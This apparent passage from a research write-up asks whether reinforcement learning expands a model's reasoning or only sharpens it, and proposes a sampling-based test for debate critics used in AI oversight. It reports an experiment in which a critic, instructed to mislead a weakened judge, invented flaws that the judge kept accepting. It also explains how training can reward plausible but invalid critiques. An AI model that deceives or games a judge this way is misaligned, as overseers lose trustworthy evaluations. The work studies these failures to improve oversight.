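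Cheng and colleagues most often found the pattern that Yue and colleagues had described, in which training raised accuracy on a single attempt but lowered coverage at 1,024 attempts. BoxNet, a planning puzzle, was an exception. After Qwen3-14B was trained on mathematics alone, its single-attempt accuracy on BoxNet rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent, and its coverage at 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 percent.

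Some of this gain may come from better formatting. Wu and colleagues also saw expansion on BoxNet, and they note that their base model was partly competent but failed to follow the required format. Cheng and colleagues started from a purely pretrained model, which likely had the same problem. But their instruction-tuned Gemma model also gained coverage on BoxNet while its single-attempt accuracy fell, which better formatting alone wouldn't explain.

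In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) raised the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. In each of three rounds, they sampled the current model 256 times per problem and picked 20 problems that it solved rarely or never. They trained it to imitate a teacher's solutions to these problems, then continued with reinforcement learning.

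Sixty solutions are not many, but they contain information from outside the model, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to reinforcement learning. Imitation alone can widen coverage. Wu and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate written solutions and another by reinforcement learning on the same problems, then tested both on OlympiadBench with 256 attempts. The imitation version gained 49 problems and lost 25, while the reinforcement learning version gained 25 and lost 61.

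### The search agent's five extra problems

Zhai and colleagues claim that reinforcement learning expands what a model can do with a search tool, even if it doesn't do so in mathematics. Their best evidence is 100 questions that each need two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. Compared with the base model, the trained model gained five of these questions and lost one. On the mathematics control it gained three and lost three, so the improvement with search is not much larger than chance could produce.

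Zhai and colleagues also trained a third model, a copy of the base model, to imitate 200 demonstrations of searching, none of which involved mathematics. It solved 89 of the mathematics problems, compared with the base model's 84. They see no systematic order in differences of up to five points on mathematics, yet they call a net gain of four on the two-search questions a substantial expansion.

The split was the same on questions that compare two things and need two independent searches, but guessing may have contributed. Without searching, the base model got 6 of these 100 questions right at least once in 64 attempts, the model trained by reinforcement learning got 24, and the imitation model got 67. Neither trained model had seen the test questions before, so both had probably become more willing to answer without evidence. Comparison questions often have only two plausible answers, so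 a model willing to guess will get many of them right at least once in 64 attempts.

The comparison between the two trained models is statistically stronger. On the two-search questions, reinforcement learning solved nine that imitation missed, and imitation solved one that reinforcement learning missed. If the two methods were equally good, a split this favorable to reinforcement learning would occur about 1 percent of the time. But part of that gap comes from imitation doing worse than the base model. It solved three questions that the base model missed, but missed seven that the base model solved.

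Zhai and colleagues also read the transcripts for the five gained problems. Each time, the base model had found the first page it needed but did not follow it with a good second search. The trained model copied the relevant name directly and searched for it. This plausibly explains how training could help a model connect two steps it can already do. However, the trained model did slightly worse on a single attempt, scoring 33.5 percent against the base model's 36.3 percent, and it tried a wider variety of searches. More variety by itself could produce a small gain at 64 attempts, and sampling the base model at a higher temperature might do the same.

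The obvious next step would be to draw a larger sample from the base model on just those five questions. Two thousand attempts at each would make 10,000, fewer than the 32,000 Zhai and colleagues had already drawn from the base model on the two-search questions.

### What divides the results

The table lists some of the main results. They come from different models and tasks, so the sizes of the changes aren't directly comparable.

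| Study and task | Attempts per problem | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 11 benchmarks (ProRL-1.5B-v2) | 1,024 to 16,384 | 75% | 72% |
| Zhai and colleagues, two-search questions | 64 | 77% | 81% |
| Cheng and colleagues, BoxNet (Qwen3-14B) | 1,024 | 34% | 51% |
| Sun and colleagues, Manufactoria | 128 | 0% | 100% |
| Qu, combined string operations (Gemma) | 64 | 0% | 50% |

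Much of the disagreement depends on how rare success was before training, relative to two sample sizes. Let p be the base model's success rate on a problem, k the number of attempts in the test, and n the number of attempts the model makes during training at that problem or others with a similar solution.

- If p is well above 1/k, the test will find a base-model success, and any improvement counts as sharpening.
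- If p is well below 1/n, training will probably never sample a success, so it has nothing to reward.
- If p lies between 1/n and 1/k, the test will probably miss the success and training will probably find it. This is where expansion is easiest to get.

A problem that the base model solves once in 500 tries will usually look impossible in a test of 64 attempts. With more attempts, fewer problems will appear to be newly solvable after training. Wu and colleagues used thousands of attempts and found few gains.

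The limit at 1/n comes from the way common training algorithms compare samples. GRPO, which most of these studies use, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives response i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where rᵢ is its reward, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The algorithm makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If every response fails, all the rewards are zero. Every advantage is then zero too (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero), and as Cai and colleagues point out, the model learns nothing from the group's rewards. With 16 responses and a success rate of one in 1,000, this happens to 98.4 percent of groups.

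Qu's experiments on five-digit strings show this most directly. Qu taught small models two operations, gave some of them worked examples that combined the operations, and then trained all of them with the same reinforcement learning. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B.

| Worked examples of combinations | Coverage at 64 before | Accuracy on one attempt before | Accuracy on one attempt after |
|---|---|---|---|
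| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 18% | 6% | 45% |
| 300 | 89% | 75% | 99% |

All three versions could perform each operation separately almost perfectly, but the first did not produce even occasional complete solutions for training to reward. Very few such solutions were needed. Qu taught other models only one of the operations before showing them 300 examples that combined the operations, after which they solved between 2 and 9 percent of problems at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning then raised their accuracy on a single attempt from under 1 percent to between 17 and 40 percent.

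Qu concludes that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. If the model already produces complete solutions, training makes them more frequent. If it has the component skills but rarely combines them, training may teach it to do so, provided it occasionally succeeds. If it lacks a component skill, it probably needs other training first.

Many of the reported expansions involve combining steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues' model merged rules, and Zhai and colleagues' model linked two searches. Wu and colleagues found their few gains mostly in puzzles where the base model could produce the pieces of a solution but rarely put them together. Training can expand the set of complete solutions within a model's reach by making it more reliable at steps it can already do. If a solution needs five steps and the model gets each one right 20 percent of the time,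 it completes the solution once in 3,125 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 60 percent, it succeeds 8 percent of the time.

Longer training can help a model discover such combinations. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment, merged steps began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered single steps only after 12,500. A test halfway through would have missed most of the effect, as would a test of the Manufactoria model during its 450 steps without improvement. But longer training can also reduce the range of problems a model can solve. Wu and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already solve 88 percent of OlympiadBench problems within 256 attempts, so it had few left to gain and many it could lose. After 30 training steps it had gained 13 problems and lost 22, and after 300 steps it had gained 5 and lost 61.

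The reward matters too. Partial credit helped the Manufactoria model start learning when complete solutions were too rare to reward. Comparing successes with failures also seems to help. Abdulsalam and colleagues tried rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own successful attempts and discards the failures. The model learned faster at first, then stalled, and it produced many invalid merged steps. A successful attempt can contain a bad step, which the model then learns to imitate. GRPO can discourage that step if it appears more often in failed attempts at the same problem.

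### What carries over to debate

Two searches found no study that compares a trained debater's refutations with samples from its base model. The main debate-training studies measured other things. Arnesen and colleagues found that the judge became more accurate when the model trained against an opponent, but not when it trained to persuade the judge without one. Neither this result nor the accuracy figures of Kenton and colleagues show whether the base model could already produce the critic's arguments.

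Those accuracy figures are also a poor guide to the quality of the critiques. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed a critic to mislead a weakened judge. The critic invented flaws throughout training and the judge kept accepting them, yet Alice's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

The results on mathematics and code suggest that the starting model matters a lot. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent debate experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the starting model could already solve most of the problems and criticise most of the solutions. Training would mainly have sharpened refutations that model could already produce. Kenton and colleagues' own model still had much to learn in both roles, so training had more room to expand its abilities.

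Debate also has a fallible judge, and this changes what happens when none of the samples succeed. Kenton and colleagues sampled several responses at the same point in a debate and scored each by eight votes. Suppose Bob writes four critiques of a wrong solution, none of them valid, and they win 1, 2, 1 and 0 of the eight votes. Under the GRPO formula, their advantages are 0, 1.41, 0 and −1.41. If one of four critiques had been a real refutation and had won every vote while the others won none, its advantage would have been 1.73. The algorithm would therefore promote the luckiest invalid critique almost as strongly as a genuine discovery. (Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm that may not rescale rewards in this way.)

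A critic can keep learning from groups that contain no valid refutation, but it learns whatever the judge rewards. This could sometimes help, since a judge might give a little credit to a critique that points to the right line without explaining the error, much as Sun and colleagues gave programs credit for passing some of the tests. But their partial reward counted tests the program had actually passed, and they still had to switch to a strict reward to get complete solutions. Debate is meant for tasks that have no answer key, so there is no strict reward to switch to.

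With a capable enough judge, training might favor valid refutations. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate improved on letting one side argue alone only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. Above that level, the improvement held across code, logic and mathematics. If a judge can't tell a valid refutation from one that is merely plausible, training won't reliably favor the valid one, however often the critic samples it.

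Unlike a mathematics problem, Bob's opponent changes during training. Suppose Alice's errors are at first mostly copying mistakes, which Bob exposes half the time, and occasionally subtle gaps, which he exposes once in 1,000 attempts. Alice soon learns to avoid the copying mistakes. Nearly all her remaining errors are then subtle gaps, and 98 percent of Bob's groups of 16 critiques contain no valid refutation. Training may stall on the flaws Bob most needs to learn to find. It could go better if Alice's errors become harder gradually, because Bob could then build on each refutation he learns, as the models did in Cai and colleagues' curriculum. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that critics that didn't train alongside Alice worked no better than the judge alone. This suggests that adapting to Alice matters, but it doesn't show that the critic learned new refutations.

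Bob rarely sees the same solution twice, so what he learns also has to carry over to new ones. Sun and colleagues tested this kind of transfer with programs that simulate bouncing balls. Their trained models did well on harder versions of familiar problems and fairly well on problems that combined skills they had practised separately, but poorly on problems that needed a qualitatively different approach. If critics behave similarly, debate training is more likely to enable a critic to find refutations that combine checks it already knows than refutations that depend on an unfamiliar idea.

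A false claim can have many valid refutations. If training brings one of them within the model's reach, that counts as expansion for that argument, but the base model may already have been able to refute the claim in other ways. Most of the mathematics studies check only whether the model reached the right answer, so their results are better evidence of whether a critic can refute a false claim than of which argument it uses.

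Cheng and colleagues also counted the distinct approaches a model took to each question. The average fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, even though some of the trained model's responses used approaches missing from the base model's samples. A trained critic could also refute more claims while using fewer kinds of argument. That would matter if the judge failed to follow the argument the critic usually made, or if the next false claim could only be refuted by an argument the critic no longer used.

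## Combining the measurements into a verdict on one refutation

It makes sense to start with the measurements that take the least compute and to stop as soon as one of them settles the question. Many refutations need only the first two or three.

### The order of the tests

The tester first decides which budgets need a verdict. Qu recommends fixing thresholds before seeing what training did, then varying them to check whether the conclusion changes. In a debate test, the tester can't fix everything before training because the target refutation comes from the trained debater. But the budgets, prompts and level of matching don't depend on the target, so the tester can choose them before reading any transcripts.

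| Test | Tokens, at 2,000 per attempt | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Almost none | The critique doesn't refute the claim |
| 200 samples from each model | 0.8 million | The trained debater doesn't repeat the refutation, or the base model makes it at least twice |
| Likelihood under the base model | 0.8 million, read rather than written | A few wordings together exceed the threshold |
| 20,000 samples from the base model | 40 million | Nobody needs a verdict for a larger budget |
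| Rare-event estimate | 40 million, plus calibration | This is the last test |

Bob can win the debate even if his refutation is invalid, because a judge who rules only on Alice's final answer, as in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, can side with him for a bad reason.

Two hits from the base model in the small sample put p₀ above 0.0012, about eight times the threshold for 20,000 attempts. A single hit could be luck, so the tester continues the test. If the trained debater doesn't repeat the refutation in 200 new samples, training hasn't made it common, so there is little to explain.

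Scoring likelihoods takes less compute than drawing the small sample, but the tester does it afterwards because the scores mean little without other critiques to compare them with. This test rarely ends the process, since only short texts can exceed the threshold. It is mainly useful for locating the decisive step, which the tester can then look for on its own in the large sample. Yang had language models compare a trained model's successful derivation with a failed one by its base model. An author checked a random sample of the steps that only the trained model seemed to have, and confirmed ten of them. Nine of the ten appeared in the base model's other samples.

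The large sample must include at least as many attempts as the budget allows. For example, with no hits in 20,000 attempts, the upper bound on p₀ is 0.00015, which is exactly the threshold for a budget of 20,000.

The rare-event estimate comes last because it needs calibration on refutations with known rates. Measuring those rates with 100,000 samples takes another 200 million tokens.

### An invented case

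The numbers in this example are invented. Alice solves a long problem about positive numbers x, y and z and concludes that it has exactly one solution. Along the way she divides by x + y, by y² + 1 and, much later, by x − z. The first two are never zero, but x − z can be, and the case x = z contains a second solution she missed. Bob, played by the trained debater, gives this solution and explains that she lost it when she divided by x − z. A program confirms that his values satisfy the original equations.

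In new samples from the same point in the debate, the trained debater makes this refutation 60 times out of 200, and the base model never does. The refutation has low perplexity under the base model except at one step. Where the debater writes "check whether x − z can be zero", the base model nearly always checks Alice's arithmetic instead.

The tester then draws 20,000 critiques from the base model. None contains the missed solution, but 1,400 of them (7 percent) make the same type of argument, objecting that Alice may have divided by zero. All 1,400 are wrong because they refer to x + y or y² + 1.

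Finally, the tester draws 20,000 outputs from the trained debater and weights them by importance sampling. About 6,000 of them contain the refutation. The estimate of p₀ is 0.000002, or one in 500,000. At that rate, the base model had only a 4 percent chance of making the refutation at least once in its 20,000 attempts, so the two results are consistent.

| Budget | Tokens | Threshold | Expected hits | Verdict |
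|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 attempts | 40 million | 0.00015 | 0.04 | Out of reach |
| 1.5 million attempts | 3 billion | 0.000002 | 3 | Borderline |
| 5 million attempts | 10 billion | 0.0000006 | 10 | Within reach |

Training therefore counts as expansion for a budget of 20,000 attempts and as sharpening for a budget of five million. The evidence for expansion is stronger. The expansion verdict is based on direct sampling, and the importance-sampling estimate would have to be 75 times too low to contradict it. The sharpening verdict is based entirely on that estimate, and would be wrong if the estimate were more than about 3.3 times too high.

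An error of that size is quite possible. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's weights to make chosen events more frequent, then used importance sampling to estimate how often the original model produced them. They checked the estimates against independently estimated probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷ under GPT-2 Small, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 powers of ten, or a factor of 16. In the invented case, an error that large in either direction would put the expected number of hits in five million attempts anywhere from 0.6 to 160. The tester should call the refutation "probably within reach" at that budget unless calibration shows that the estimator does better.

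The base model already raised division by zero in 7 percent of its critiques, but all 1,400 of these objections were mistaken. The trained debater raises it in at least 30 percent, since every instance of the target refutation is an objection of this type. Training therefore sharpened a type of argument the base model already used, but at 20,000 attempts it expanded the model's ability to expose this particular error. If the 1,400 objections had been valid, the base model could have exposed the error about once in 14 attempts, and the debater's refutation would have mattered much less for safety.

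### When the measurements disagree

The tests measure different things, so their results can appear to conflict. The table lists the most likely explanation for each pattern of results and what the tester can claim from that pattern.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What the tester can say |
|---|---|---|
| No hits, but low perplexity | A few unlikely choices in otherwise predictable text | Out of reach at this budget, though the style is familiar |
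| Hits only under a better prompt | The training prompt rarely draws the argument out | Out of reach under one prompt and within reach under the other |
| A familiar type, but a new instance | A habit carried over from other solutions | Expansion for the instance, sharpening for the type |
| The decisive step, but no complete refutation | The critic ran out of tokens or dropped the point | Only the step is within reach under this length limit |
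| Frequent hits, but the debater's decisive step is very unlikely | The base model finds the flaw another way | Within reach |
| Rare-event estimate far below the observed hit rate | The debater has stopped using some wordings | Use the observed rate |
| Rare-event estimate far above the zero-hit bound | A false match with a large weight, or different sampling settings | Use the bound until someone finds the error |

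Low perplexity with no hits is common because training changes few tokens. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* finds that a base model and its trained version prefer different next tokens at about 4 percent of positions. These few differences barely raise the perplexity, even if the refutation depends on one of them. The verdict therefore has to come from the large sample.

Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings of a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. If adding a general instruction such as "check every division" raises the refutation's rate from one in 500,000 to one in 1,000, the training looks less impressive, but the base model would still have missed the flaw under the original prompt.

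If training taught a general habit, we would expect to see a familiar type with a new instance. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in small language models trained from scratch on text puzzles. For example, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and the model has to switch to another tool after the key fails. In one run, the model never tried switching tools at one of the nine kinds of obstacle during reinforcement learning, but its probability of switching there still rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned to switch at the others.

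Their experiments also help to judge how the debater in the invented case learned its refutation. The researchers counted the groups of attempts in which at least one attempt switched and won. A run had an even chance of learning to switch when about 35 such groups were expected over the whole run. Suppose the debate run sampled 500,000 critiques in groups of 16, and each critique had a one-in-500,000 chance of containing a refutation like Bob's. Only about one group would be expected to contain one. The figure of 35 is specific to their puzzles, but one is so far below it that carryover from easier cases of division by zero is the better explanation.

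If the decisive step appears without the rest of the argument, the tester should check how many attempts ended at the token limit. Yang found that between a tenth and a third of the trained models' gains came from problems that the base model never solved but where it left some attempts unfinished. Yang checked 57 of these problems for a decisive step and found it in the base model's samples for 56. Raising the limit to 64,000 tokens helped, but the base models still solved fewer than half of the problems of this kind that the trained models got right.

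The opposite mismatch occurs when complete successes are common but the expected steps look unlikely. Qu suggests reading the successes before drawing any conclusion. If they use other steps, the tester expected the wrong ones. If they follow the expected steps, the measurement of those steps is faulty. If their reasoning is invalid, they are not real successes.

Disagreement between sampling and a rare-event estimate is easiest to interpret when sampling has produced hits. Five verified hits in 20,000 attempts put p₀ above 0.00008, so an estimate of 0.000002 must be too low, however small its reported error. A second estimate helps if its method fails in different cases. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and shifts the sampling budget towards promising partial texts during generation.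 Its estimate wouldn't depend on the trained debater's preferred wordings, but it could still miss versions of the refutation that look unpromising at first.

### Testing the procedure on known cases

The procedure can give the wrong verdict even when each step works on its own, so the best check is to run the whole procedure on arguments whose origin the tester already knows.

To check that the procedure can find a rare argument, the tester picks one that the base model makes about once in 5,000 attempts and measures the rate on new samples. The tester then fine-tunes a copy of the base model on the base model's own examples of the argument, until the copy makes it in about 30 percent of its critiques. A colleague who doesn't know how the copy was made tests it as if it were a trained debater. The 20,000 base samples should contain the argument about four times, with a 98 percent chance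 of at least one occurrence, and importance sampling should give a rate near one in 5,000. The correct verdict is that the argument was within reach. The measured rate is also one of the calibration points for the rare-event estimate.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues had more control over rarity because they wrote all their models' training data. They varied how often the data showed the switch after two failures, from once in 23 decisions to once in 23,000, and the base models switched about as often as the data did. They also checked their estimator against direct sampling. Nobody can control the full training data of a large model this way, so a debate tester has to measure the rate instead.

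The procedure also has to detect arguments that really are new, and fine-tuning on a stronger model's output is a good way to create a test case. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, and the trained version solved clearly more problems even when both models had many attempts at each one. A debate tester could have a stronger model write critiques, choose an argument that never appears in a large sample from the base model, and fine-tune a copy of the base model on critiques that use it. If the copy then makes the argument in new samples, the procedure should classify the argument as out of the base model's reach.

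This check can be circular. If the matcher doesn't recognise the base model's wording of the argument, it will miss the argument both when the tester confirms that it is absent and when the colleague runs the test. It is safer to use an argument that depends on information the base model can't have. For example, the tester could invent a programming library in which one function returns 17 for an empty list, and give the documentation only to the stronger model. The base model could then produce the number only by chance.

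One success of each kind is weak evidence. Even if the procedure gives the right verdict on ten out of ten known cases, its error rate on such cases could be as high as 26 percent.

A second debate-training run from the same base model tests whether the training reliably produces the refutation. It can't change p₀, which depends only on the base model. In one set of 210 runs by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, 138 learned to switch on none of the nine obstacles, 53 learned to switch on all of them, and 19 fell in between. Of two runs with the same settings, one could learn to switch on all nine and the other none. If each run has a one-in-three chance of learning an argument, two runs will disagree 44 percent of the time. So a second debater that never makes the refutation doesn't show that the first result was a mistake. If it does make the refutation, its samples can also be used for importance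 sampling, and they may word the refutation differently.

Neither run shows that debate was necessary, because training on the same problems with another reward might have had the same effect. A comparison model trained on the same problems in a different way, like the imitation model of Zhai and colleagues, would help test this. In a debate test, another copy of the base model could criticise the same solutions but be rewarded for correctly labelling them as right or wrong.

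### What a report has to state

Small choices can change the result. Wu and colleagues say that their repairs to prompts and answer formats are why their puzzle results for the trained model differ from the ones its developers published. For others to repeat a debate test, the report should include:

- the exact base and trained checkpoints, and any instruction tuning or reinforcement learning the base model had already been through;
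- the debate transcript up to the point where the tester cut it, and what happened to the private reasoning;
- every prompt the tester tried, with the temperature, top-p cut-off, length limits and tools, and the number of attempts that ended at a limit;
- the target refutation, the evidence that it is valid, and the matching rule with its borderline examples;
- the matcher's instructions, recall and false-match rate, any repairs to the outputs before matching, and how many hits a person read;
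- the number of samples and hits for each model, prompt and level of matching, since pass@k alone doesn't reveal them;
- the texts scored for likelihood and the reasoning placed before each one;
- the source of the samples for any rare-event estimate, the distribution of their weights, and the calibration results;
- the budgets in both attempts and tokens, and whether the tester chose them before or after seeing the results;
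- the number of critiques sampled in training, per claim and in total, and the number of training runs;
- the results of the known cases, and of every other refutation the tester examined, including those that turned out to be invalid or within reach;
- the sampled critiques themselves, so that someone who prefers a different matching rule can apply it without paying for the samples again.
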